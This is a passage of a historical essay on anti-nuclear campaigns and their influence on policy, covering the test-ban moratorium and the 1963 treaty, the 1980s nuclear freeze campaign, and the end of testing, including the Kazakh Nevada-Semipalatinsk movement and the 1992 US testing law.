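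That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a network of about 170 monitoring posts could detect most tests. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. When Strauss protested, Eisenhower told him that the AEC's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future". All three countries rushed through final tests in the autumn and then stopped.

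The voluntary halt lasted almost three years. Eisenhower extended it in 1959 over the objections of the AEC and the Defense Department. By then 77 percent of Americans wanted it to continue. At the end of that year he declared the United States free to resume testing, but he did not resume it.

### The argument over inspections

The three governments spent the moratorium trying to negotiate a permanent ban, but they could not agree on how to verify it. A test in the atmosphere releases radioactive debris that other countries can collect from the air. An underground test may leave no sign except a tremor, and the tremor from a small test looks much like an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted the right to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors.

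New data then made the problem look worse. After some underground tests in late 1958, the Air Force office that tracked foreign explosions reported that far more Soviet earthquakes would resemble bombs than the Geneva experts had thought. The office had overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, but its work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years. Albert Latter, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force, calculated that a country could muffle a bomb by exploding it in a huge cavern. A 10-kiloton bomb would need a cavern of about a million cubic meters. Few people thought that practical, but nobody could show that the theory was wrong, and Teller and other opponents of a ban emphasized it.

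Khrushchev said the inspectors would be spies. He later admitted that he had also objected because they would have discovered "we were in a relatively weak position". His suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower hoped that inspections would open Soviet society to outside observers. The two sides argued for years over how many inspections a year the Soviet Union would accept.

| Date | American and British position | Soviet position |
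|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10, with private authority to settle for 5 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Some inspections, number left open | None |

The alternative was to ban only the tests that were easy to detect. John McCone, who had replaced Strauss at the AEC and wanted to keep testing, suggested this in January 1959. Dulles told him it was politically impossible, because the Soviets would walk out and the United States would get the blame. Eisenhower made a similar offer that April anyway, and Khrushchev rejected it because he wanted a complete ban. The two sides came closer to agreement in the spring of 1960, but the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit where they might have settled the matter collapsed.

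### Testing resumes

American public opinion also turned against the testing halt. In July 1961, during the superpowers' confrontation over Berlin, a Gallup poll found Americans in favor of testing by two to one, according to the JFK Library. Less than two years earlier, more than three-quarters had wanted the halt to continue. President Kennedy told his National Security Council in early August that the country "should clearly resume testing fairly soon", but he worried about the reaction at the United Nations.

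Khrushchev spared Kennedy the decision by resuming Soviet tests on 1 September. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest in history. Kennedy ordered underground tests within days of the first Soviet explosions but put off atmospheric tests until April 1962. Even then he worried that someone would photograph a mushroom cloud over Nevada. The nuclear powers carried out 178 tests in 1962, a record according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003).

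The new tests also prompted a one-day strike by a new group, Women Strike for Peace. On 1 November 1961 women in 60 American cities left their homes and jobs under the slogan "End the Arms Race—Not the Human Race". Turnout is usually given as 50,000, but Robinson (2021), in *The Power of Women Strike for Peace*, notes that this figure comes from the organizers and that the group's own historian could not verify it. Many of the strikers belonged to SANE and found it slow and hierarchical. The new group kept no membership lists, partly so that anti-communist investigators would have nothing to seize.

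Members of Women Strike for Peace wore hats and white gloves to demonstrations and brought their children. They lobbied Congress and called for boycotts of fresh milk. When the House Un-American Activities Committee summoned 14 of them in December 1962, supporters brought babies to the hearing and handed roses to the witnesses. The first witness told the congressmen that mothers putting breakfast on the table saw strontium-90 as well as "the Wheaties and milk". The committee had damaged other peace groups, but this hearing made it look foolish.

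Pauling also continued to protest. In April 1962 he picketed the White House, and the next evening he attended Kennedy's dinner there for Nobel laureates. He also wrote to Jacqueline Kennedy that strontium-90 was building up in her children's bones, as it was in other children's, according to The Attic's *The Genius, His Wife, and the Bomb*.

### Cousins's shuttle and the treaty

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 scared both leaders and made them keener on a deal. Cousins became their go-between almost by accident. Pope John XXIII had asked him to see Khrushchev about relations with the Vatican, and Cousins offered to carry a message from Kennedy as well. *Looking Back*, an article by Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, reports that Cousins talked with Khrushchev for more than three hours in December, and that within a week Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting the principle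 of inspections.

The letter led to a quarrel over inspections. Khrushchev believed the Americans would settle for two to four a year, and he had persuaded his colleagues to accept two or three. Khrushchev felt cheated when Kennedy asked for more. At Kennedy's request, Cousins went back in April 1963 and spent six hours persuading Khrushchev that it had been "an honest misunderstanding". Khrushchev replied that the next move was Kennedy's. Cousins then urged Kennedy to make a great speech about peace and supplied a draft. Kennedy gave the speech at American University on 10 June, announcing talks in Moscow and promising not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not test there either.

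On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that exempted underground tests and therefore needed no inspectors. The negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished in ten days, and their governments signed the treaty on 5 August.

Kennedy still needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, could probably have defeated it by testifying against it. He promised them an aggressive underground testing program and more money for the weapons laboratories in return for their support. The AEC also kept ships, aircraft and staff ready to resume atmospheric tests, at a cost of at least $1.6 billion by the time Congress ended this readiness program in 1993. Cousins ran a citizens' committee that campaigned for the treaty. The Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19 on 24 September, and it came into force on 10 October.

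### How much the public caused

The best evidence that the public influenced policy comes from what officials said in private. Dulles advised a halt in a secret memo, where he had no reason to flatter protesters, because testing was hurting the country abroad. Eisenhower told his weapons scientists that the United States could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms" (quoted in PeaceVoice's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World*). The National Security Archive's *Current "Mini-Nukes" Debate Echoes Test Ban Failure 40 Years Ago* (2003) concludes from declassified documents that world opinion played a "central part" in both presidents' support for a ban.

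Waging Nonviolence's *mass mobilization stopped nuclear war* (2017) goes too far in saying that Eisenhower's administration never planned to halt testing until popular protest "boxed in" the government. Eisenhower had been interested in a moratorium since 1954, and by 1958 his own scientists were telling him that a halt would preserve the American lead. The pressure that worried Dulles came mainly from overseas, from voters in Japan and West Germany and from a Soviet propaganda campaign that exploited their fears. SANE was only five months old at the time. Still, Strauss and the Pentagon had blocked a halt for four years, and the damage to America's reputation seems to have finally outweighed their objections. Public opinion probably made a large difference to whether the moratorium happened, though American campaigners can claim only part of the credit.

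Campaigners often cite Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, on the 1963 treaty. Robinson reports that Wiesner gave the credit for persuading Kennedy "not to the arms controllers inside government" but to Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Pauling. Wiesner was one of those arms controllers himself and could have claimed some of the credit. But Kennedy had supported a test ban since 1956 and needed less persuading than the remark suggests. Bridger, in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, describes the treaty as the culmination of work by elite physicists with influence on policy. Kennedy also had a strategic motive, as he badly wanted to stop China and other countries from getting the bomb.

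The missile crisis, the usual rival explanation, can account for the hurry in 1963 but not for the idea of a treaty, since Kennedy and the British had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in September 1961 and, in August 1962, a treaty very like the final one. Khrushchev did not agree until 1963, when he was quarreling with China and wanted better relations with the West. American protesters had no electoral leverage over him, and their only direct contact with him was through Cousins. Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger thought the State Department would never have proposed the American University speech on its own, and Khrushchev called it the best by any president since Roosevelt. Cousins may well have hastened the treaty, but he did so as a trusted messenger with access to both leaders, which very few activists have.

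The treaty exempted underground tests because they were harder to detect, but that does not explain why anyone wanted a ban that left them out. Some of Kennedy's advisers doubted that such a ban would do much to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, because a country could still develop them underground. The clear benefit was less fallout, and fallout was on the agenda because people had spent nine years complaining about it. Khrushchev himself told the negotiators that a ban of this kind met the demands of world opinion. Without the protests, the two governments might well have signed some agreement after the Cuban missile crisis, but they would have been less likely to choose a partial test ban.

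### What stopped and what went underground

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, and the two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. After the 1963 treaty, the three countries stopped atmospheric testing. France and China refused to sign. France held about 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific up to the mid-1970s, and China held 23 between 1964 and 1980.

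Even so, the air got much cleaner. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the St. Louis researchers found strontium-90 levels had dropped by half in children born in 1968.

The arms race continued with underground tests, which the treaty allowed as long as no debris crossed the tester's borders. Testers drilled a shaft or tunnel, placed the bomb at the bottom and sealed the opening so that the rock would hold the radioactive material. This cost more than testing in the open, but the laboratories had been practicing since the 1950s and now had extra money. The United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, and some were fifty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The earlier period includes most of the moratorium, which makes the comparison a little unfair. Still, about three-quarters of the roughly 2,000 nuclear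 tests in history took place underground, most of them after the treaty.

The treaty was a partial concession. The protesters wanted an end to all testing, which many of them saw as a first step towards disarmament. The treaty ended only the superpowers' open-air tests, which had put strontium-90 in milk. The limited ban had started as a proposal from the AEC, whose chairman wanted to protect testing, and the Joint Chiefs accepted it only after Kennedy guaranteed that tests would continue underground. However, a complete ban was not on offer, as negotiators had failed for five years to agree on inspections. Without the limited treaty, the superpowers might have gone on testing in the open air.

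### From activism to apathy

The sharpest criticism of the treaty is that it led the movement to lose its supporters. Kimball and Boese write that by removing the most visible part of the arms race, the treaty "unexpectedly tempered public pressure" for a complete ban. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer 1984) documents how fast the pressure fell. The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64 percent in 1959 to 16 percent in 1965. The number of magazine articles about nuclear weapons dropped steeply after 1963. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, drew only 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded.

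Boyer thinks one reason was that the danger had become invisible, since tests had moved underground and mushroom clouds no longer appeared on television. The treaty also looked like progress, so people assumed that governments were dealing with the problem. Even the radical group Students for a Democratic Society cited it in 1963 as evidence that the administration could be trusted to avoid nuclear war. Boyer's other causes include enthusiasm for nuclear power, the reassuring theory of deterrence and, above all, the Vietnam War. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds that some activists were exhausted after a decade of campaigning.

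The timing helps separate the treaty's effect on the movement from Vietnam's. The Student Peace Union collapsed almost a year before the American escalation of February 1965, so the war cannot fully explain the movement's decline. Still, student activists at the University of Wisconsin had already dropped the nuclear issue for Vietnam in the autumn of 1963. By 1969, Vietnam had plainly displaced nuclear war as a public concern, with 63 percent of Americans listing Vietnam among the country's top problems and 2 percent listing nuclear war. SANE dropped "Nuclear" from its name that year. Women Strike for Peace had also made Vietnam its main concern, although some of its leaders kept working for a complete test ban.

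The part of Boyer's argument about visibility fits the moratorium less well. The superpowers tested no nuclear weapons from late 1958 to August 1961, yet the movement grew. Students founded the Student Peace Union in 1959, and SANE filled Madison Square Garden in May 1960. Fallout from earlier tests was still coming down, which kept the subject in the news. The halt was also temporary, and the talks might fail at any time, so campaigners had something to defend. In 1963 they had a signed treaty, and relations with Moscow were improving. The sense that the matter was settled probably did more to shrink the movement than the lack of visible explosions, and many of the remaining activists then turned to Vietnam.

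Large protests against nuclear weapons did not return until around 1980, and diplomats finished a treaty banning all tests only in 1996.

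## The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s

The Americans who revived the protest against nuclear weapons around 1980 wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop adding to their arsenals. About seven in ten Americans agreed, some 11 million people voted for a freeze in 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a resolution supporting one the next year. The superpowers never adopted a freeze, and Congress kept paying for new missiles. In 1987, however, President Reagan, who had opposed every nuclear arms control agreement his predecessors negotiated, signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles. Historians still disagree about how much the campaign contributed to the treaty.

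### Forsberg's proposal

Randall Forsberg began her career in disarmament as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm. Martin's *Calling to Halt* (2011) reports that she learned there how the test ban talks of 1963 had stalled when the Americans insisted on seven inspections a year and the Russians on three, and that she wondered why they didn't compromise on five.

By 1979 Randall Forsberg was studying for a doctorate at MIT and giving talks to peace groups, several of which wanted the United States to stop building nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. That December she told them that if they asked both superpowers to stop, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you". She recalled the speech in an interview with Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" came out in April 1980.

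The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* describes Randall Forsberg's proposal. The United States and the Soviet Union would stop making uranium and plutonium for weapons, stop building and testing warheads, and stop testing, building or deploying nuclear missiles and new bombers. They could still repair their existing weapons or replace them with others of the same type. They could also improve their non-nuclear defenses against aircraft and submarines.

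Forsberg wanted the freeze to cover nearly everything because a partial limit would push the arms race into whatever remained legal, as the 1963 treaty had pushed testing underground. A complete halt would also be easier to check, since any new missile would be a violation. In *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, Forsberg proposed verifying the freeze with satellites and on-site inspection. An arms control specialist quoted in the Texas Observer (1982) questioned whether the two sides could verify a halt to warhead production.

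Forsberg also thought the moment was right for a freeze. The two arsenals were roughly equal, but the next generation of missiles would be accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles before they could be launched. In a crisis, each government would then have a reason to fire first.

The Reagan administration denied that the arsenals were equal. In ten years the Soviet Union had deployed three new types of intercontinental missile and the United States none. A freeze would cancel the American replacements and leave some 600 Soviet intermediate-range missiles able to strike US allies, with nothing comparable on the Western side. Forsberg's supporters answered that the United States had more warheads and many more bombers. Other experts accepted that the sides were equal but thought a treaty covering so much would take years to negotiate. That was a serious objection to the freeze as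 a treaty, but some of these experts endorsed it anyway as a way to push Reagan into talks.

### How the demand spread

The freeze proposal got little notice until activists in western Massachusetts put it on the ballot in November 1980. The movement's leaders were dismayed because they thought it was too soon for a vote. The proposal won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it, in districts that also voted for Reagan. In March 1982, 159 of Vermont's 180 town meetings endorsed a freeze.

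People could understand the freeze without knowing anything about missiles, which had not been true of earlier arms control proposals. Forsberg told Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that the proposal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral" to involve people. The word "freeze" helped, and AI protesters have since adopted it in the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Because the demand applied equally to Moscow, opponents found it harder to call it surrender. Reagan's officials drove many people to the campaign by talking about fighting and surviving a nuclear war while putting off negotiations.

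The organizers worked to look respectable. They turned down offers of office space from groups on the East Coast and put their headquarters in St. Louis, and Forsberg said she wanted the movement "very middle class". In California the businessman Harold Willens paid for media consultants and direct mail. He added a promise to the ballot measure that the United States would verify Soviet compliance, and he removed a line about spending the savings on social needs, which polls suggested would lose almost 10 percent of voters. The measure passed by 52 percent to 48, so it might have failed without his edits.

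On 12 June 1982, between 750,000 and a million people gathered in New York for what was then the largest political rally in American history. That autumn, ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties voted on freeze measures, none of them binding on the federal government. The measures passed in nine of the states and all but three of the localities. The Kroc Institute, a peace studies center, reports that more than 18 million people voted on them, 60 percent in favor.

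Polls showed even more support. An April 1982 survey found 74 percent in favor of a verifiable freeze by both sides and 18 percent against, and five polls in 1983 averaged 72 percent in favor and 20 percent against. Wittner's *Disarmament movement lessons from yesteryear* (2009) puts peak support at 80 percent.

Europeans were protesting at the same time, mainly against NATO's plan to station new American Pershing II and cruise missiles in five countries. Hundreds of thousands of people marched in Bonn, London, Paris, Rome and Amsterdam in 1981 and 1982. Membership of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament grew from 9,000 in 1980 to more than 100,000 in 1985. Some Europeans also used more confrontational methods than the Americans. Women camped outside the air base at Greenham Common in England, where 96 cruise missiles were to be stationed, and repeatedly blockaded it. In December 1982,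 30,000 women linked arms around its nine-mile fence.

### What Congress did with it

Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution on 10 March 1982, and two members of the House introduced an identical one. The resolution was already weaker than the campaign wanted. Forsberg had called for an immediate halt, but the resolution said the superpowers should "decide when and how" to achieve one. The campaign had planned to spend years organizing locally before it went to Washington, and it had little control over what happened there.

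Reagan backed a rival resolution that called for a freeze only after both sides had cut their forces to equal levels. Activists called this the "phony freeze" because the United States could keep building new weapons in the meantime. On 5 August the House voted 204 to 202 to replace the original freeze resolution with a version of the one Reagan backed.

The White House was worried enough to organize against the campaign. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, told the historian Lawrence Wittner that he had chaired a group of officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies, and sent them around the country to speak against the freeze. In November 1982 Reagan said "foreign agents" had helped to start the movement. An FBI report released the next March found no evidence that the Soviets directed it.

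Freeze supporters claimed a gain of 20 to 30 House seats in the 1982 elections. The number is hard to verify because the economy was an even bigger issue that year, but the new House was friendlier to the freeze. It spent 42 hours over six days on the resolution, according to Mackay's *The nuclear freeze resolution*. At first the majority defeated attempts to exempt Reagan's build-up and to make the freeze optional, as NZPA-Reuter's *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea* reported in March 1983. But Republicans kept offering amendments and delaying a final vote, and the text, which their leader Bob Michel compared to "50 pounds of jello", grew from 16 lines to 152.

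On 4 May, just before the House passed the resolution by 278 to 149, Reagan's supporters won their most important change by 221 to 203. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* explains that any freeze would now lapse if the two sides did not agree on reductions within a set time. The summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, part of a database of congressional votes, lists other provisions:

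- Until both countries had ratified an agreement, the United States could go on modernizing and deploying its weapons.
- NATO's plan for new missiles in Europe could go ahead if there was no agreement.
- A freeze should not stop the United States from taking measures with its strategic systems "to protect U.S. lives".
- Either side could replace weapons one for one with the same type.

Some of these changed little. Forsberg's freeze was also mutual, so it would not have stopped American production before the Soviets agreed, and it already allowed like-for-like replacement. The time limit weakened the freeze more, because a government that disliked it could end it by stalling in the next round of talks. Representative Leon Panetta told colleagues during the debate that "you can interpret anything you want in this resolution".

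Both sides claimed victory. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1983), the president welcomed the resolution's time limit, called the rest "ambiguous" and declined to support the resolution. The Republican-controlled Senate never passed it. Kennedy forced a vote in October by attaching a freeze to a debt-ceiling bill. He expected to lose, but freeze supporters wanted every senator on record before the election year.

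Meanwhile, Congress was voting on the MX missile, the largest part of Reagan's build-up. The table shows those votes alongside the votes on the freeze. The tallies come from Voteview, except July's, which is from the Christian Science Monitor's *House vote shows MX support slipping* (1983).

| Date | Chamber | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 1982 | House | Put reductions before a freeze | Passed, 204 to 202 |
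| 4 May 1983 | House | Adopt the amended freeze resolution | Passed, 278 to 149 |
| 24 May 1983 | House | Release money to develop the MX | Passed, 239 to 186 |
| 25 May 1983 | Senate | Release money to develop the MX | Passed, 59 to 39 |
| July 1983 | House | Cut $2.6 billion for the first 27 MX missiles | Failed, 207 to 220 |
| 31 October 1983 | Senate | Set aside Kennedy's freeze amendment | Passed, 58 to 40 |
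| 1 November 1983 | House | Cut $2.2 billion for MX missiles | Failed, 208 to 217 |

The House voted to fund the MX missile twenty days after it voted for the freeze. 186 members opposed the missile and at most ten did not vote, so at least 82 of the 278 members who had supported the freeze must have voted to fund the MX.

Reagan did not win every funding vote. In December 1982 the House refused $988 million to start building the MX missile, and the Christian Science Monitor's *On the MX, Congress follows public* described the vote as the first in memory by either chamber against a nuclear weapon. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, pointed out that Congress had only delayed the money. But over the next few years, opponents cut the program from a planned 200 missiles to 50. Anti-nuclear lobbyists deserve some of the credit, though the MX was also an unusually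 easy target because ranchers and the Mormon Church had opposed the original plan to move the missiles around a huge stretch of Utah and Nevada.

### Star Wars and the 1984 election

In March 1983, while the House was still debating the freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program to shoot down missiles in flight. Critics called it "Star Wars". Martin argues that the initiative weakened the campaign. Activists had won people over by describing the horror of nuclear weapons, and now the president was describing it too and offering to make the weapons obsolete.

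The speech doesn't seem to have changed many minds about the freeze, since support in polls was almost the same in 1983 as in 1982. It may have done more to shift public debate away from the freeze. News coverage of the campaign dropped quickly after 1983, and voters who feared nuclear war could now find something to like in either party.

The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, and their candidate, Walter Mondale, had long supported it. Reagan campaigned as a man of peace, met the Soviet foreign minister shortly before the election, and beat Mondale easily. Cortright quotes Henry Maar, a historian of the freeze campaign, who says the result did it "irreparable damage". Cortright disagrees, because anti-nuclear groups kept growing until about 1986. Both can be right, because the freeze was fading as a demand while the organizations the campaign had built were still strong. In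 1987 the Freeze Campaign merged with SANE, the group from the test ban protests.

### Who deserves credit for the 1987 treaty

The campaign failed if judged by whether the superpowers froze their arsenals. The evidence is the record of votes in Congress and the new weapons that entered service after 1984. Martin partly blames the movement's politeness, arguing that it had no radical wing to make politicians bargain with the moderates. The European protests are evidence against this, since the women at Greenham Common were as disruptive as his argument requires and NATO still began deploying its missiles in 1983.

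Wittner and Cortright think the campaign succeeded indirectly, and they point first to the timing. Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" in April 1982, weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution. In May he announced that talks on strategic weapons would open in June. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power almost three years later, so he cannot explain the change. Knopf's statistical finding that protest encouraged such talks also supports Wittner and Cortright's view.

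Testimony from people who disliked the movement also suggests that it influenced the administration. McFarlane said officials saw the freeze as a threat that "could affect the election in '84". George Shultz, the secretary of state, recalled Reagan telling him in the autumn of 1983 that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader and propose abolishing nuclear weapons. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* quotes the conservative organizer Terry Dolan complaining that the peace movement had "co-opted the administration". Dolan had no reason to flatter the protesters, but he did have a reason to exaggerate, since he wanted to pull Reagan back to the right.

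*Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that after the backlash of the early 1980s, Reagan's officials rewrote the theory behind their arms control policy to make the policy look legitimate at home and abroad. On this reading, the freeze campaign forced the government to make a better case for its policy but may not have changed the policy's aims.

The European protests contributed more to the treaty than the American freeze campaign did. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its new missiles if the Soviets scrapped theirs. That evening Richard Burt, a State Department official, told the British activist Mary Kaldor, "We got the idea of the 'zero option' from your banners". According to the History News Network, which reports the remark, the administration adopted the idea to weaken its critics. The freeze proposal had not yet reached Congress, and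 European activists sometimes complained that the Americans paid too little attention to the missiles covered by the zero option.

Reagan's admirers credit Western firmness for the missile deal. Kieninger, who studied the period in the Hoover Institution's archives, describes NATO's policy from 1979 as an offer to limit the missiles combined with a threat to deploy more if the Soviets refused. The evidence for firmness is that NATO's missiles arrived in 1983 and the Soviets agreed to remove their own four years later. If the marchers had stopped the deployment, NATO would have had much less to trade. But Cortright acknowledges that the talks were largely deadlocked until Gorbachev took over in 1985, when the missiles had been in place for more than a year. Neither firmness nor protest therefore works very well as a full explanation.

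Gorbachev's rise to power best explains the timing of the treaty. Wittner replies that the peace movement had converted Gorbachev. He met its leaders often, and he told the Washington Post in 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organizations. He may have meant it, but it was also a politically useful thing for a Soviet leader to tell an American newspaper. Without better evidence from Moscow, the movement's influence on him remains the weakest part of Wittner's case.

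The European protesters probably had a large influence on what NATO offered, and the American campaign sped up the talks and made it safer for Reagan to compromise. Neither would have been enough without a Soviet leader willing to accept the offer. The freeze campaign therefore deserves some credit for the treaty, though fairly little. The treaty covered only one class of missiles and did not stop the rest of the arms race.

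### Why seven in ten was not enough

The campaign's own leaders described their support as "a mile wide and an inch deep". A New York Times/CBS poll found 72 percent in favor of a freeze, but the numbers roughly reversed when respondents were told that a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage. Reagan made that claim whenever he attacked the freeze, so most Americans supported it only if they didn't believe him about the balance of forces.

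Few people chose a candidate because of the freeze. In April 1982 the Federation of American Scientists thought it could become "a kind of 'nuclear right to life' movement", whose voters would punish any legislator who stood in the way. If that had happened, members of Congress would have risked their seats by voting for the MX missile. In 1984 Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won heavily even though most Americans supported it. Voters had other concerns, and Reagan was by then talking about peace himself.

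The simple slogan that drew crowds to Central Park was also easy for politicians to adopt. Because the freeze resolution cancelled no weapons, a member of Congress could vote for it to please the 72 percent who favored a freeze, then vote to protect a missile factory. The campaign tried to prevent this in December 1983 by asking Congress to cut off money for testing warheads and for testing and deploying new ballistic missiles, as long as the Soviets stopped too. Members could no longer support the freeze and still vote for the MX missile, and the National Academies report that the number of supporters in Congress shrank.

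The narrower approach gave activists a demand that Congress could enforce by itself, since it controls the budget. They concentrated on nuclear test explosions, and in 1986 the House voted for the first time to cut off most of the money for the tests.

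## The end of nuclear test explosions, 1985 to the present

Underground testing, which the 1963 treaty had left legal, ended in the 1990s. The Soviet Union conducted its last test in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. France and China stopped in 1996, when governments agreed on a treaty banning all nuclear explosions. That treaty is still not in force, but North Korea is the only country known to have tested since 1998. The most effective protests of this period took place in Kazakhstan, then a Soviet republic.

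### Gorbachev stops alone

On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet tests and invited the United States to join him. He meant the halt to last until the end of the year but extended it through 1986.

The Reagan administration refused to join the moratorium. In a statement, the White House said that the Soviets had broken the previous moratorium in 1961 with some 40 explosions in a few weeks, and that the United States needed tests to keep its weapons safe and reliable for as long as it depended on them for deterrence (Reagan Library, 1985). The Nuclear Museum says a halt would also have stopped the development of Star Wars, though this can be true only of the part that used nuclear explosions to power lasers.

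Officials also dismissed the offer as propaganda. FBIS (1986), an analysis by the US agency that monitored foreign broadcasts, judged that Gorbachev had designed his August 1986 extension mainly to appeal to Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. That was probably right, but he also made concessions that Soviet leaders had always refused to make. In December 1985 he offered to admit American inspectors if the United States stopped testing too, and Time reported that the administration suddenly "began listening".

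Private scientists got to the Soviet test site before any government inspectors did. In *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) describe how they helped arrange the visit. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, made an agreement with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and in July 1986 American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan to set up three stations around the main Soviet test site. Their instruments recorded higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally used, which made it easier to tell explosions from earthquakes.

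The next month, the House voted against test funding, as freeze campaigners had wanted. The measure covered tests above one kiloton and applied only as long as the Soviets also stopped testing. The three physicists credit the monitoring project with a "dramatic impact" on the House, though they are judging their own work. The Soviet Union resumed testing in early 1987, and the Senate did not agree to a halt until six years after the House vote.

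### Nevada-Semipalatinsk

The Soviet military carried out 456 tests at Semipalatinsk, in eastern Kazakhstan, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2011). In February 1989 radioactive gas leaked from two underground tests there. Kruzman (2024), in *Long live the test ban*, reports that a pilot from a nearby air base phoned Olzhas Suleimenov, a famous poet who was running for the Soviet parliament. Suleimenov used a scheduled television appearance on 26 February to denounce the tests and call a public meeting.

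Two days later, about 5,000 people came to the Writers' Union in Alma-Ata, the capital, and founded an antinuclear movement. They called it "Nevada", after the American test site, and later "Nevada-Semipalatinsk". Suleimenov thought Moscow would never stop testing while the United States continued, so he wanted a campaign that reached both countries. More than a million people signed the movement's petition within weeks. On 6 August some 50,000 people gathered near the village of Karaul and threw stones onto a pile, a Kazakh way of casting out evil.

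The authorities tried openness at first, inviting activists and journalists to watch a test in July, according to the Nevada-Semipalatinsk Movement's *Chronology of the Movement 1989-1990* (1990). Further tests followed in September and October. By then coal miners in Karaganda were also demanding an end to testing. After an explosion on 19 October, the miners and the activists announced that every major enterprise in Kazakhstan would join a strike if there was one more test, and the Soviet Union never tested at Semipalatinsk again.

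Swarthmore College's *Kazakhs stop nuclear testing* reports that by December the government had admitted cancelling 11 of 18 planned tests because of the movement. In early 1990 it offered to close the site by 1993 after 27 more tests, but the activists refused. Some Soviet legislators wanted to move the tests to Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago. The activists opposed that too and formed a joint committee with people from the region. The military still carried out one test there on 24 October 1990, the last in Soviet history.

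In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Gorbachev and failed. Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, took advantage of the confusion and closed Semipalatinsk by decree on 29 August. The decree, which kt.kz quotes, says he acted partly "in deference to social demands".

Kazakhs still argue about who closed the site. *Kazakhstan Marks 36 Years Since the Last Nuclear Test at the Polygon* (Sorbello and Fisk, 2025) quotes Kamila Smagulova, who studies the movement and complains that the public story gives Nazarbayev the credit. The dates support her, since testing at Semipalatinsk had stopped 22 months before his decree, while Moscow was still in control and wanted dozens more tests.

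Still, the protesters could not have done this a few years earlier. In 1986 Soviet forces brutally put down student demonstrations in Alma-Ata. By 1989 Gorbachev was allowing more open criticism, the economy was failing, and Nazarbayev quietly supported the movement because he wanted more independence from Moscow. Togzhan Kassenova, a historian of Kazakhstan's nuclear past, told Kruzman that plans to limit testing existed before the movement did, but that even a few more years of tests would have done harm. The movement therefore seems to have strongly influenced when testing at Semipalatinsk stopped, but it probably had less effect on whether Soviet testing ended at all, since the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

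The movement faded after its victory. Nazarbayev made Suleimenov an ambassador, which many people saw as a way to remove a rival.

### The American law of 1992

In October 1991 Gorbachev announced another one-year halt to testing, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin soon did the same. The Reagan Vision's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium* says this forced the United States to examine whether it still needed to test.

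American campaigners had been preparing for this moment. In the spring of 1990, American Peace Test, a group that organized civil disobedience at the Nevada site, took a Kazakh activist and a representative of the Western Shoshone, a Native American people, on a speaking tour of ten western states.

According to LCV, an environmental lobby group, the House voted 237 to 167 in June 1992 for a one-year moratorium that would end if any former Soviet republic tested. In the Senate, Mark Hatfield, who had co-sponsored the freeze resolution ten years earlier, joined Jim Exon and George Mitchell in proposing a stricter measure. Supporters of testing said the country needed tests to develop safer warheads. LCV's *Nuclear Testing Ban* replied that an accident scattering plutonium from a warhead was among the least likely risks to the public, and that a billion dollars would be much better spent on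 reducing exposure to lead or benzene.

The senators' amendment became section 507 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 102-377* (1992), with these terms:

- The United States could not test before 1 July 1993.
- It could then carry out up to 15 tests by the end of September 1996, and no more than five in any reporting period. Almost all had to be of warheads with new safety features, and Congress could block them.
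- After 30 September 1996 it could not test at all, unless another country did so after that date.
- The president had to give Congress a plan for a worldwide ban by the same deadline.

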